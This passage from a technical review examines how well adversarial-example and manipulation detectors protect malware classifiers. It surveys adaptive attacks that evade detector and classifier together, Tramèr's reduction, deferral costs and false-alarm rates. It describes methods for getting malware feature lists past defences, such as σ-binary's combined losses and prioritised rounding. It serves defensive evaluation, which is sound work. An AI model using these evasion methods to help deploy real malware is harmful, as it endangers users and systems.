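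MalProtect would be slow if it stored a whole day of queries. Its worst-case time per file was 0.4 to 0.6 seconds with 10,000 stored queries and grew in proportion to the number stored, so a million would raise it to 40 to 60 seconds, or about half that on a graphics processor. Fingerprints like Blacklight's would be much faster to search, but a defender would need a fingerprint that padding doesn't change.

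Storage is less of an obstacle. Rashid and Such report 0.08 megabytes for 10,000 queries, which is 8 bytes per file, too little to hold even a short list of features. But even at 100 bytes per file, the history would take only about one megabyte.

The defender also needs the history of submissions in one place. A scanner that runs entirely on the customer's device, as Drebin was designed to, sends the vendor no queries, so an attacker can buy a copy and test against it unobserved. *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns* (2019), a study of detecting organised attacks on malware detectors, concluded that monitoring on the device alone would fail if the attacker's files received confident scores. Even a vendor that scans files online sees only its own customers' queries, and an attacker can develop a file against one vendor's product and then use it against another's customers.

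Vendors could close part of this gap by sharing their histories, but that would increase the privacy risk. Chen, Carlini and Wagner warn against keeping customers' queries longer than necessary, and stored apps can be sensitive just as stored images can. A company's in-house app can contain the addresses of its internal servers, and Drebin's feature list includes network addresses. Hashing the features would hide them from casual inspection, but anyone could guess an address, hash it and check whether it was in the history. Keeping a separate history for each account would limit what vendors pool, but as *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) notes, such a defence assumes that the service can identify its users and that they rarely cooperate. When Feng and colleagues attacked the account-based defence of Chen, Carlini and Wagner, the most efficient attacks needed only two or three accounts.

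## Why such detectors failed for images, and whether the reasons apply to malware

Like the stateful defences that Feng and colleagues broke, many earlier image defences worked until somebody attacked them directly. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including designs that others later applied to malware, such as the extra output class and kernel density. Against an attacker who knew about the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. How far these results apply to malware depends on why the image detectors failed.

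### Attacking the classifier and the detector as one model

Carlini and Wagner's basic attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces the label the attacker wants, minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. The penalty ℓ falls as the classifier's score for the chosen label rises above its scores for the others, and c sets the weight of this penalty relative to the size of the change.

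Some of the ten detectors were neural networks trained on attack samples. Gong, Wang and Ku trained a second network to separate manipulated images from ordinary ones. When Carlini and Wagner manipulated handwritten digits without trying to evade this network, it caught 98% of them. The extra output class that Grosse and colleagues added to their classifier caught 98.5%.

To defeat the second network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single function G, which has one output for each ordinary class and one more for "manipulated":

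G(x) for class i = Z(x)ᵢ

G(x) for "manipulated" = (D(x) + 1) · max Z(x)

Z holds the scores the classifier computes before turning them into probabilities, and D is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags the image. Suppose the classifier's highest score is 10, for the digit 3. If D is 0.5, the "manipulated" output is 15, the highest score, so the image is labeled manipulated. If D is −0.5, that output is 5, and the image is classified as a 3.

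The attacker can now run the ordinary attack on the merged model G, because an image that G labels as a digit has also passed the detector. This attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, rose only from 2.05 without the detector to 2.31 with it. The extra-class network needed no merging, and the attack on it also succeeded every time, with an average change of 2.26. Both detectors caught about 98% of the attacks that ignored them but none of those built against them. An attacker who had to train a copy of the extra-class defence on separate data still succeeded 98% of the time.

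### Two misleading successes

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector relied on a quirk of the handwritten digit images. It breaks an image down into patterns, ordered by how much they vary across ordinary images, and manipulated digits made unusually heavy use of the patterns that vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are nearly always black in the original digits but not after an attack. The difference disappeared on colour photographs, and even on digits an attacker could avoid it by leaving the border unchanged. Malware detectors can also rely on quirks of their data, which may be why Grosse and colleagues' two-sample test worked on Android apps.

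Feinman and colleagues' dropout uncertainty at first seemed to survive. When Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier as before, the detector still caught 60% of the manipulated images. They attributed this to their own method, because the uncertainty score varied so widely that no value of c worked well. They then drew several versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and searched for one change that fooled all of them, which succeeded 98% of the time. On colour photographs, the change had to be about five times as large as for the undefended network, though it was still invisible to people. They considered dropout uncertainty the only defence they had not completely broken.

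An evaluator who had stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly reported that the detector was robust. Some of the adaptive tests of PAD, ADD and MalProtect may have overstated robustness for the same reason.

### Later work on images

Since then, some researchers have trained image detectors against attackers who know about them, as PAD does for malware. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) left the classifier unchanged and trained only the detector, a method they call RADAR. They used an orthogonal attack, as Li and colleagues had on PAD, and let each pixel change by at most 16 of its 255 brightness levels.

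Before this training, the detectors identified an ordinary attack perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. Against the adaptive attacks, the AUC was mostly 0.00, meaning they rated manipulated images as less suspicious than genuine ones. After the training, the average AUC was about 0.99, and at most 6% of the adaptive attacks succeeded at a 5% false positive rate. In a separate comparison at 8 levels per pixel, dense-layer analysis, one of the older detectors, stopped none of the orthogonal attacks.

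Attack success against RADAR reached 17% at some limits on the size of the attacker's changes but generally fell at higher ones, which is suspicious. As in the tests of CADE, a higher limit still allows every smaller change, so the attacks at 16 levels must have missed changes that would have worked. Lapid and colleagues also saw the attacker's search stall after a few steps and took this as a sign of robustness. It could equally mean that the search had got stuck, as Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout did.

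*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports more modest results. Its detector, called a verifier, begins as a copy of the classifier and learns the correct labels of images that fool the classifier and are hard for the verifier itself. It flags an image if it gives a low probability to the classifier's label. The thresholds were set to flag about 5% of ordinary images, and attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 levels. Under these conditions, adaptive attacks still got past the verifier 51% to 58% of the time, while older detectors based on confidence or activations let through 97% to 100% of such attacks. Without training against adaptive attacks, the verifier let through 99.8% on CIFAR-10, so this training accounts for nearly all of the gain.

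The gain depended on the kind of change. The verifier failed about 95% of the time on two of the three image collections against an attack that limited the total change to the image instead of the change per pixel. Its training had not included this attack. *GraphRectify* (2026), by the same two researchers, also notes that adaptive attacks can often bypass detectors that look reliable against other attacks, and it tests its own detector with attacks that target both models. Training against adaptive attacks has thus made image detectors better than those of 2017, but mainly against the kinds of attack used in training.

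### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, with unlimited computing time, a defense that detects changes of a given size to an image can be turned into one that classifies images correctly despite changes half that size. Detection therefore has at most a factor-of-two advantage in the size of the change, although noticing that something is wrong with an image seems easier than identifying what it shows.

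A detector is robust on an input x at distance e if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance e, either gives the right label or rejects it. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that is robust at distance e/2. The classifier takes an input x̂, which someone may have altered by up to e/2, and works as follows.

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label.
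2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within e/2 of x̂ for one that the detector does not reject, and returns that input's label.

Any input x′ that the search finds is within e/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within e/2 of the original x, so x′ is within e of x. The detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the label of x′ is correct. The search always finds an input, because x itself is within e/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.

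Error-correcting codes can likewise detect more errors than they can correct. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two errors, since neither 001 nor 011 is valid, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

The search makes the classifier impractical. With 10,000 yes/no features, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to change exactly five of them. For images, the classifier would have to solve an optimisation problem for which no efficient method is known. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr cites evidence that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, limits robust classifiers. He therefore thinks a slow classifier with record-breaking robustness would be about as surprising as a fast one.

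If a detector withstands changes of size e, there must be a classifier that withstands changes of size e/2. Researchers know fairly well how robust the best classifiers are, so they can use this relationship to check published claims about detectors. Tramèr checked 14 detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than the best known. The table shows four detectors whose designs were described earlier. The accuracy with detection is a lower limit, calculated by subtracting the detector's false positives, its missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary errors from 100%.

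| Detector | Images | Accuracy with detection at distance e (%) | Best robust classifier at e/2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | handwritten digits | 98 | 94 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (Ma and colleagues) | handwritten digits | 99 | 72 |
| Density and uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 43 | 36 |
| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | ImageNet | 67 | 54 |

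Tramèr treats each published figure as if it held against every possible attack. However, most of the 14 papers reported results only against fixed attacks, and some, such as *Feature Squeezing*, claimed no more than that. The check therefore shows how far such figures are from what the detectors would achieve against the best attack.

RADAR appears to fail the same check. With one network design on CIFAR-10, Lapid and colleagues report 93.4% ordinary accuracy, a 5% false positive rate and practically no successful attacks when each pixel can change by up to 16 levels. These results imply that a classifier exists with at least 88% accuracy against attacks of up to 8 levels. The best classifier Tramèr cites reaches 79% against attacks of only 4 levels. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier does not fail the check, because it missed more than half of the attacks.

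The reduction also works in the opposite direction. A classifier robust at e/2 can be turned into a detector robust at e, which rejects an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to another input within e/2. Results for detectors with mathematically proven robustness are consistent with this. The best proven classifier was 39% accurate at 4 levels per pixel, and the best proven detector was 37% accurate at 8.

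### When attackers can only add features

Tramèr does not discuss malware. The claims about malware below are inferences from his proof, except those credited to a source.

The proof requires that the distance between two inputs is the same in both directions, and that two steps of e/2 never take an input further than e from where it started. Tramèr points out that the second condition fails for adversarial patches, which cover part of an image, if a patch's size is measured as the number of adjoining pixels it changes. The first condition fails for malware when attackers can add features but not remove them.

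Suppose a malicious app has features A, B and C, where A is the permission to send text messages, and the detector withstands any addition of up to two features. The attacker adds D, and the detector rejects the result. The classifier must now search nearby lists for one the detector accepts, and it can do so in two ways:

- If it removes features, it may find the original list, but it may also find B, C and D. No attacker could have produced that list from this app by adding features, so the detector's guarantee does not cover it. The detector may well label it benign, because the permission to send texts is missing.
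- If it adds features, the guarantee covers every list it finds, but the detector may reject them all. The classifier then has to guess.

The reduction therefore fails for a detector that withstands only additions, but it still holds for one that withstands both additions and removals, because the number of features that differ between two apps is a distance metric.

### Distance and function

The size of the attacker's change also matters less for malware. With images, a limit on the change ensures that the picture still shows the same thing, so a detector is useful if it forces the attacker to make larger changes. Kernel density, for instance, raised the average change on digits from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point, according to Carlini and Wagner, people begin to notice. Malware has no comparable limit, since its victim never sees the feature list. Tramèr's theorem allows a detector to withstand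 changes twice as large as a classifier can, but even that would be of little use against an attacker who can add hundreds of features in one slice of borrowed code.

Nti notes that malware differs from images because its authors must keep the program working and because each feature has a fixed meaning. An image attack can change every pixel slightly in whichever direction helps, which is why Carlini and Wagner got past a second network with changes only about a tenth larger. A malware author has to make discrete changes that a real program can contain.

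Under these constraints, an attacker must also evade the manipulation detector, and some malicious apps may have no working version that evades both the detector and the classifier. The image results don't show how often this happens, because image attackers faced hardly any such constraints. They do show that a failed attack is poor evidence that no evasive version exists.

### Why flagging turns into classification

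In a ten-class image task, an attacker may want to make any object look like any other, so a detector that rejects an image as manipulated still leaves nine or ten possible labels. Malware detection has two labels, and normally only malware authors have a reason to manipulate files.

This makes the link between detection and classification much simpler than in Tramèr's proof. Given a classifier f and a detector g, define a new classifier h that labels a file malicious if f does or if g flags it, and benign otherwise. If, for some set of alterations, every altered version of a malicious file is either labelled malicious by f or flagged by g, then h labels them all malicious. The argument needs no search and no distance, so it holds whether or not attackers can remove features. h also withstands the same alterations as the pair, whereas the classifier in Tramèr's construction withstands alterations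 only up to half the distance.

In conservative mode, h is the combined decision rule. The classifier and the manipulation detector then form a single classifier, so catching manipulated malware with them is exactly as hard as classifying that malware correctly.

Any limit on classifiers therefore applies to the pair, including the limit that Demontis and colleagues found for close mimicry. The pair has to beat both the undefended classifier and the best single classifier with the same false positive rate, which could be the original classifier with a stricter threshold. The uncertainty flag on PDFrate would show no improvement in that second comparison.

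The classifier and detector together may still be better than any single classifier the defender could have trained. PAD withstood gradient-based attacks better than attack training without a detector did. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier is itself a classifier trained to label manipulated images correctly. These results are evidence that using two networks can be a good way to build a robust classifier, but they don't show that manipulated files are easier to recognise as manipulated than as malicious.

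The argument fails if somebody manipulates benign files too, for instance to get a competitor's product blocked. It also does not cover classifiers that name the malware family, since a flag does not identify the family.

### Deferral and new information

Flagging becomes a separate task if a flag has a cost of its own. *ATRO* (2020), a method for adversarial training with a rejection option, uses a standard scheme for two classes in which a wrong label costs 1 and rejecting an input costs c. Applied to malware, it gives these costs:

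| Outcome | File is malicious | File is benign |
|---|---|---|
| labelled malicious | 0 | 1 |
| flagged in conservative mode | 0 | 1 |
| flagged in deferred mode | c | c |
| labelled benign | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are identical, as the argument above implies. Deferral differs from both labels if c is between 0 and 1/2. At 0 the defender could defer every file without penalty, and at 1/2 or more deferring would never be better than choosing the likelier label, which is wrong at most half the time. With c at 0.1, the defender should defer an app with a 30% chance of being malicious, since labelling it benign has an expected loss of 0.3, but not an app with a 5% chance, for which the expected loss is 0.05.

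*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) describes a theoretical setting in which robust classification is provably hard for a classifier that must label every input, but a classifier that may answer "don't know" is provably robust. Making this classifier stricter also makes it answer "don't know" more often for ordinary inputs. This advantage of abstaining cannot arise in conservative mode, where "don't know" already means "malicious".

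Deferral makes evasion harder only indirectly. It makes false alarms less harmful, so the defender can lower the detector's threshold and flag more files. At the same threshold, both modes accept the same files.

Deferral can also make a system look more accurate than it is. On unattacked Android apps, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi found that PAD's detector without attack training had a false positive rate of 10.63% in conservative mode and 3.24% in deferred mode. The second figure excludes the apps the system deferred. *Don't Trust Us* (2026) describes an Android system that gives no verdict when an app's score falls between two thresholds. Deferral likewise improved every measure on the apps the system decided, "at the cost of losing deferred samples".

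The deferred files still need a verdict, and re-examining the same features cannot improve it unless the first model used them badly. A sandbox run or a submission history can improve it by adding information that the features lack. For example, two identical files can deserve different verdicts if one arrives after thirty near-copies, and copying benign features does not erase those earlier submissions. The limit that Demontis and colleagues describe applies only to the features a model uses.

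A defender who could obtain this information quickly for every file would give it to the classifier and would not need a separate detector. Obtaining it is slow, so Ponte and colleagues built faster versions of OBELISK that run only some files. A manipulation detector can help by choosing which files to run, but the attacker can then target this choice, as happened with those versions.

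## How manipulation detectors fare against attackers who know about them

An attacker who knows that a manipulation detector protects a classifier will look for changes that get past both. Most of the malware tests described so far tightly restricted this attacker. Against ADD, for example, the attacker could make only ten submissions per app. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi gave the attacker every advantage in feature space, and nearly all the defences they tested collapsed.

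### The attacker's problem

An adaptive attacker starts from a malicious app's feature list x and looks for an altered list x′ that solves this problem:

minimise the number of features in which x′ differs from x
subject to f(x′) = benign, g(x′) ≤ τ, and every feature of x′ equal to 0 or 1

Here f is the classifier, g is the detector's score and τ is its threshold. Nobody can solve this exactly for 10,000 features in reasonable time, so researchers turn the conditions into penalties and minimise a sum:

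classifier loss + C · detector loss

The classifier loss falls as the classifier's output moves towards "benign", and the detector loss falls with the detector's score. The weight C balances the two. If C is too small, the attack evades the classifier but not the detector, and if C is too large, it evades the detector but not the classifier. Li and colleagues describe C as notoriously difficult to set, and mention attacks that avoid it by working on the two losses in turn. The other common solution is to search for a suitable C for each file.

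Jafari and Shameli-Sendi built their attack, σ-binary, on the weighted sum, with these two losses:

classifier loss = max( z₁ − z₀, −κ₁ )
detector loss = max( g(x′) − τ, −κ₂ )

z₁ and z₀ are the classifier's raw scores for "malicious" and "benign", and κ₁ and κ₂ are small safety margins. The lower limits keep the attack from making up for failure against one model by overshooting against the other. Suppose C is 1 and one candidate has z₁ − z₀ = −10 but a detector score 2 above the threshold, while another has −1 and is 1 below the threshold. Without the limits, the first candidate's total is −8 and the second's is −2, so the attack would prefer the first, which the detector flags. With both margins set to 1, the totals are 1 and −2, and the attack prefers the candidate that gets through.

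A third term keeps the number of changes small. The attack works with fractional values while it searches, and for each feature changed by an amount δ it adds

δ² / (δ² + σ)

divided by the number of features. With σ at 0.001, a change of 1 counts as 0.999 and a change of 0.1 still counts as 0.91. A large change to one feature therefore costs hardly more than a small one, so the attack concentrates on a few features. It also resets very small changes to zero as it goes.

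An attacker has a different objective when the defence repairs files instead of flagging them. Zhou and colleagues define the adaptive attack on their purifier as one that maximises the classifier's error on the repaired feature list. The attacker has no detection threshold to stay under, because the purifier never rejects anything.

### How careless rounding protects a defence

An attack that searches through fractional values must convert its result to zeros and ones, which many attacks on images were not designed to do. The simplest conversion rounds each value to the nearer of 0 and 1. Another rounds at random, so 0.7 becomes 1 with 70% probability.

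Suppose a linear classifier labels an app benign if its score is 0 or less, and a malicious app scores 3.0. The app lacks ten features that each have a weight of −1. An attack that minimises the sum of squared changes will raise all ten features to 0.3, which brings the score to 0 with a sum of 0.9. Adding three whole features would also bring the score to 0, but with a sum of 3. Rounding the attack's values to the nearest whole number sets all ten features back to 0, which returns the score to 3.0. Random rounding, which sets each feature to 1 with probability 0.3, adds at least three features in only about 62% of cases. An evaluator who used either rounding method could report that the classifier withstood the attack, although adding three features defeats it.

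Jafari and Shameli-Sendi propose prioritised binary rounding, which sorts the features by how much the attack changed them. It then sets them to 0 or 1 one at a time, starting with the largest change, until the file evades the defence. In the example, it stops after adding three features.

The three methods were tested on the output of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises squared changes. The attack evaded the undefended network in only 49.45% of cases with the better of the two older methods, but in 100% with prioritised rounding. Against PAD-SMA, the same change of method raised the evasion rate from 8.25% to 36.82%. The first comparison should worry anyone who reads evaluations of malware defences, because with the older method a network with no defence appeared to withstand about half the attacks.

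Rounding can still cause a solution that barely succeeded before to fail. Once the search has settled, σ-binary therefore varies the two margins κ₁ and κ₂ to look for a better solution slightly to either side of the decision boundary.

### How weak optimisation changes the ranking

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also criticise earlier evaluations for running attacks with few steps and the same settings against every defence. They gave each gradient-based attack 10,000 steps and tuned it to the model under attack. When allowed to change any number of features, every attack got at least 99.8% of the malware past the undefended network. The table shows the percentage that got past three of the defences under the same conditions. AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA are adversarially trained networks from earlier comparisons and have no detector. σ-zero is an image attack that minimises the number of changed inputs.

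| Attack | PAD-SMA | AT-MaxMA | AT-rFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-binary | 94.6 | 96.6 | 99.5 |
| PGD-ℓ2 | 79.9 | 91.8 | 89.2 |
| σ-zero | 79.6 | 92.6 | 86.0 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 75.5 | 84.1 | 85.5 |
| PGD-ℓ1 | 69.1 | 32.8 | 80.0 |
| Mimicry | 67.2 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 36.8 | 65.4 | 68.4 |

The ranking of the defences by robustness depends on the attack. AT-MaxMA appears much more robust than PAD-SMA under PGD-ℓ1, but much less robust under σ-zero. Every attack except σ-binary makes at least one defence look considerably stronger than it is.

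The three PGD rows are striking because PAD-SMA was trained against a mixture of these same attacks. Li and colleagues had reported that none of the gradient-based attacks they ran on Malscan got more than 16.55% of the malware past PAD-SMA. With more steps, tuned settings and better rounding, the basic versions got between 69% and 80% past it. The better attacks probably explain most of the gap, but the two studies may also have differed in their trained copies of PAD-SMA or in the changes they allowed.

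σ-binary isn't necessarily the strongest attack possible either. Its success rates are lower limits on what an attacker with full knowledge could achieve in feature space.

### The test on Malscan

For the main comparison, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked the same eight designs that Li and colleagues had compared. They also used the Malscan collection, which has 23,196 Android apps (11,583 malicious), with 10,000 Drebin-type features per app. AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA have attack training but no detector, PAD-SMA has both, and the other four defences have a detector without PAD's attack training. The attacker had white-box access to the classifier and, in the adaptive tests, to the detector as well.

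The table gives the attack success rate of σ-binary in percent, counting flagged files as malicious. The oblivious attack does not take the detector into account, so its column is empty for models without one. The last column is the median number of features that a successful adaptive attack changed.

| Model | Oblivious | Adaptive, up to 10 changes | Adaptive, up to 50 | Adaptive, no limit | Median changes |
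|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | | 94.75 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Kernel density | 91.75 | 93.07 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Dense-layer analysis | 94.17 | 91.20 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Extra output class | 61.37 | 97.45 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| ICNN, no attack training | 97.91 | 94.75 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 | 10 |
| AT-MaxMA | | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 3.32 | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 | 13 |

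Three of the four detectors without PAD's training already caught little of the malware manipulated by the oblivious attack. Dense-layer analysis flagged 5.83% of it, about the same as the 5% of ordinary validation files that the threshold was set to flag. ICNN flagged 2.09%, so it rated manipulated malware as less suspicious than ordinary files. Kernel density did slightly better at 8.25%. The attack changes only about four of 10,000 features, which is evidently too few for these detectors to pick up.

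The extra output class was the exception, flagging 38.63% of the manipulated samples. Once the attack took it into account, the extra class gave no protection, and the attacker still needed only four changes. All four detectors failed completely, with no measurable increase in the number of changes the attacker needed, since evading the undefended network also took a median of four. At ten changes, the attack's success rate against ICNN equals its rate against the undefended network to two decimal places.

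Against PAD-SMA, the attacker's knowledge made the largest difference. The oblivious attack got 3.32% of the malware through, while the adaptive attack got 94.56% through. The adaptive attack had to change more features than it did against an undefended network, but still only 13 of 10,000.

### What the detector adds to training

Before σ-binary, the evidence favoured combining a detector with adversarial training. In tests by Li and colleagues, PAD-SMA, which does this, beat AT-MaxMA against gradient-based attacks on Malscan by up to 36 percentage points. Under σ-binary, a stronger attack, AT-MaxMA is more robust at small and moderate budgets. An attacker limited to 50 changes gets 65% of the malware past AT-MaxMA, compared with 90% for PAD-SMA. AT-MaxMA also labels slightly fewer benign apps malicious, 9.61% against 10.43%.

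PAD-SMA outperforms AT-MaxMA only when the attacker may change any number of features, and then by two percentage points, or about 64 of the 3,104 malicious apps in the test. Raising the limit from 50 changes to an unlimited number increases the attacker's success rate by 31 points against AT-MaxMA but by less than 5 against PAD-SMA. This suggests that PAD-SMA's detector responds strongly to large alterations, so attackers gain little by making more changes. However, most of the malware already evades PAD-SMA with 50 changes.

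Results for mimicry attacks, which alter many features, give some support to this reading. In Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's test, mimicry got 67% of the malware past PAD-SMA and 83% past AT-MaxMA. This gap is much larger than the one Li and colleagues measured between the same two defences, so PAD-SMA's detector may be more useful against mimicry than their results suggested.

The joint training also seems to have weakened PAD-SMA's classifier. The oblivious attack made a median of 2 changes, half as many as against the undefended network. If that median covers all the manipulated samples, not just the few that got past the detector, the classifier alone is easier to fool than one with no defence. This may be because Li and colleagues gave very little weight to the classifier's error on altered malware when training on Malscan. PAD-SMA relies almost entirely on its detector, which works only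 against attackers who ignore it.

Against an oblivious attacker, though, the detector helps a great deal. The same unlimited attack got 3.32% of malware past PAD-SMA and 96.62% past AT-MaxMA, which has no detector. That advantage is unlikely to last against real malware authors if they can submit files and see the verdicts. In conservative mode, a flagged file comes back as "malicious", so an attack that learns from verdicts treats the classifier and the detector as one model, even if the attacker doesn't know that a detector exists.

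Attack training is still not a solution. AT-MaxMA also missed nearly all malware from an attacker without a limit. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025), a newer test with a different kind of attack, also found only a partial benefit. It used pairs of large language models to choose the changes, and the strongest pair evaded a classifier in up to 97.52% of cases. Adding 200 of the manipulated samples, labelled malicious, to the training data of three classifiers reduced the attack's success by just over 30% on average. If the strongest pair's success fell by about that much, it would still evade classifiers trained on its own samples roughly two times in three.

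### Altered feature lists and working apps

The strongest objection to these results is that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked feature lists and did not rebuild any apps. They assume, as earlier researchers did, that an approximate method can convert the changes back into a working file. Their formulation sets lower and upper limits for every feature, which could protect the features an app needs, but they do not list any protected features. If the attack could switch off a permission or function call that the malware depends on, some of its successes may correspond to apps that are no longer harmful.

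Side-effect features also matter, especially for PAD-SMA. Changing 13 features in a list is easy, but an attacker who inserts real code to obtain them will usually add others, and PAD-SMA's detector responds to large changes. A real attack could therefore be harder than the table suggests. Pierazzi and colleagues showed that a real attack requires a feature-space attack. This favours the defender here, because σ-binary's successes show where real attacks are possible in principle, not how often they would work.

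The test could also underestimate real attackers in some respects. He and colleagues point out that rebuilt malware can differ from the original in far more features than feature-space attacks usually change, and in more varied ways. An attack that looks for the smallest alteration tests apps close to the original, so it provides little evidence about large changes, such as transplanting a malicious function into a popular game. PAD-SMA's detector might give such an app a higher score, or a lower one if the game is ordinary enough.

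Tests on real files can also be flawed. According to *DroidBreaker*, earlier attacks on Android apps were largely impractical, and researchers overestimated their success because they only checked that an altered app could be installed and started. *DroidBreaker* instead compares the execution logs and system function calls of the original and altered apps. By this stricter test, its attack still evaded classifiers at high rates in white-box and black-box settings. *DroidBreaker* did not test the attack against a separate manipulation detector, so it is unclear how many of the altered apps would also evade one.

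The data are another limitation. The newest apps in Malscan date from 2018, and the random split mixes old and new apps in the training and test sets, so the results don't show the effect of concept drift. The researchers also report attacking all 3,104 malicious apps in a test set that holds 20% of the data, but 20% of the 11,583 malicious apps is about 2,317. They may have reused Li and colleagues' selection, which had about 3,100 malicious apps. If some of the extra apps came from the training data, the test was easier for the defences than intended, so this would not explain their poor results.

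All the adaptive figures for σ-binary come from this one study. Its code and PAD's are both public, so other researchers can check whether the ranking of the defences holds on newer apps.

### Attackers with less knowledge

Few malware authors will have a vendor's model parameters. In the Malscan test, mimicry best indicates what an attacker could do without them. It got two thirds of the malware past PAD-SMA, compared with 95% for σ-binary. Keeping the parameters secret therefore gave the defender some protection, but not enough to rely on.

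The closest counterpart for working Android apps is the adaptive test in which the attacker saw only the combined verdict of ADD and the classifier. Success rates were at most 2.56% when the test apps came from the same period as the training data, and at most 11.48% on newer apps. These figures rest on very few cases. Each test started with 100 malicious apps, but some apparently dropped out, because several of the percentages are impossible with 100 cases. For example, 1.37% matches one success in 73, and 11.48% matches seven in 61.

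The budget of ten submissions per app also favors the defender. He and colleagues estimate that AdvDroidZero, the tool in these tests, needs about ten minutes to be sure of producing an app that evades an ordinary classifier. A malware author who plans to infect thousands of phones can spend hours. The low success rates against ADD and the high ones against PAD-SMA don't show which detector is better, because the attacks differed in the attacker's knowledge, the budget and whether they had to produce a real app. Nobody has run σ-binary or anything like it on ADD.

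There is less evidence for Windows. The attacks that Ponte and colleagues ran did not take the dynamic model into account, and Yang and colleagues optimised against the classifier or the drift detector but not both together. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, the adaptive attacker is a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error which edits succeed. The setting is realistic because every altered program must still run and keep its malicious function, but the agent attacks only classifiers that retrain against it, with no separate manipulation detector. A test that attacks a classifier and a manipulation detector together on working Windows programs would fill this gap. Inserted data leaves a trace in a program's byte counts, which may be harder to hide than four extra entries in an Android feature list, or may be easier because Windows programs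 have more places for content that never runs.

### Checking a claim about a new detector

Most papers that propose a manipulation detector report high detection rates. These questions help to judge how much such a rate is worth.

- Did the attacker know about the detector? The labels vary between papers. Zhou and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the classifier but nothing about the purifier, which is an oblivious attacker, whereas elsewhere the word can mean someone who has the defender's training data.
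- Did the attack search for a low detector score, or only pick the best of a few samples made without it? In the second case, the attacker has hardly adapted.
- How did the attack perform against a model with no defence? If it failed on many samples there, it was too weak to show anything about the detector. The 49% success rate after careless rounding is a warning of this kind.
- Did the evaluators try more steps, several penalty weights and different attacks until the success rate stopped rising? A success rate that falls when the attacker may change more features indicates that the search went wrong.
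- How many changes did evasion take, compared with the undefended classifier? A success rate of 100% after 200 changes and one after four are different results, and a single figure for one perturbation budget hides the difference.
- How does the detector compare with adversarial training alone, at a similar false positive rate? Without this comparison, a detector that was trained on attacks may get the credit for what the training did.
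- What happened to flagged files? In the oblivious test, PAD-SMA's success rate for the attacker was 3.32% with flagged files counted as malicious, and 100% with flagged files left out of the count. The second figure covers only the few files that the detector missed. Both describe the same attack.
- Did the altered malware still do what the original did? Installing and starting an app is a weak check. Comparing the behaviour of the two versions is better, and a test on feature lists alone cannot answer the question.
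- How many samples were there, and how old? If no attack succeeds in 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 3%. Results on apps from 2018 also leave out whatever malware authors have learned since.
- Has anyone other than the designers attacked it? PAD-SMA withstood all the gradient-based attacks its designers tried on Malscan with at least 83% accuracy, and an outside team with a better attack brought that down to about 5%.

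## False alarms and what to do with a flagged sample

A manipulation detector scores every incoming file, and most of those files come from people who are not attackers. Defenders therefore have to deal with false alarms all year, but they lose much of the detector's protection once attackers adapt.

### Error rates with no attack under way

Before attacking their eight models, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested each one on unaltered Malscan apps. The plain network labelled 3.13% of benign apps malicious and missed 2.13% of the malware. The table gives percentages for the five systems with a detector. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

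| System | False positives, conservative mode | False positives, deferred mode | Apps set aside in deferred mode | Benign apps flagged | Malware flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense-layer analysis | 4.28 | 2.61 | 5.54 | 1.7 | 9.4 |
| Kernel density | 5.53 | 3.17 | 3.71 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Extra output class | 6.22 | 2.23 | 4.98 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| PAD-SMA | 10.43 | 7.86 | 4.56 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| ICNN, no attack training | 10.63 | 3.24 | 5.11 | 7.6 | 2.6 |

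With ICNN in conservative mode, the system wrongly labels 10.63% of benign apps. These are the benign apps it flags, plus the 3.24% of unflagged ones that the classifier gets wrong. If F is the percentage of benign apps flagged, then 10.63 = F + 0.0324 × (100 − F), so F is about 7.6. Half the apps in the collection are benign and ICNN flagged 5.11% of all apps, so it must have flagged about 2.6% of the malware.

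The detectors all flag close to 5% of the test apps because the researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of the validation files. The test apps come from the same random split, so even a useless detector would flag about 5% of them. A defender who picks a lower share gets fewer false alarms but catches less manipulated malware, as the tests of ADD at 1% and 5% showed. On newer apps, which differ from the validation data, the flagged share could end up higher or lower than the one the defender chose.

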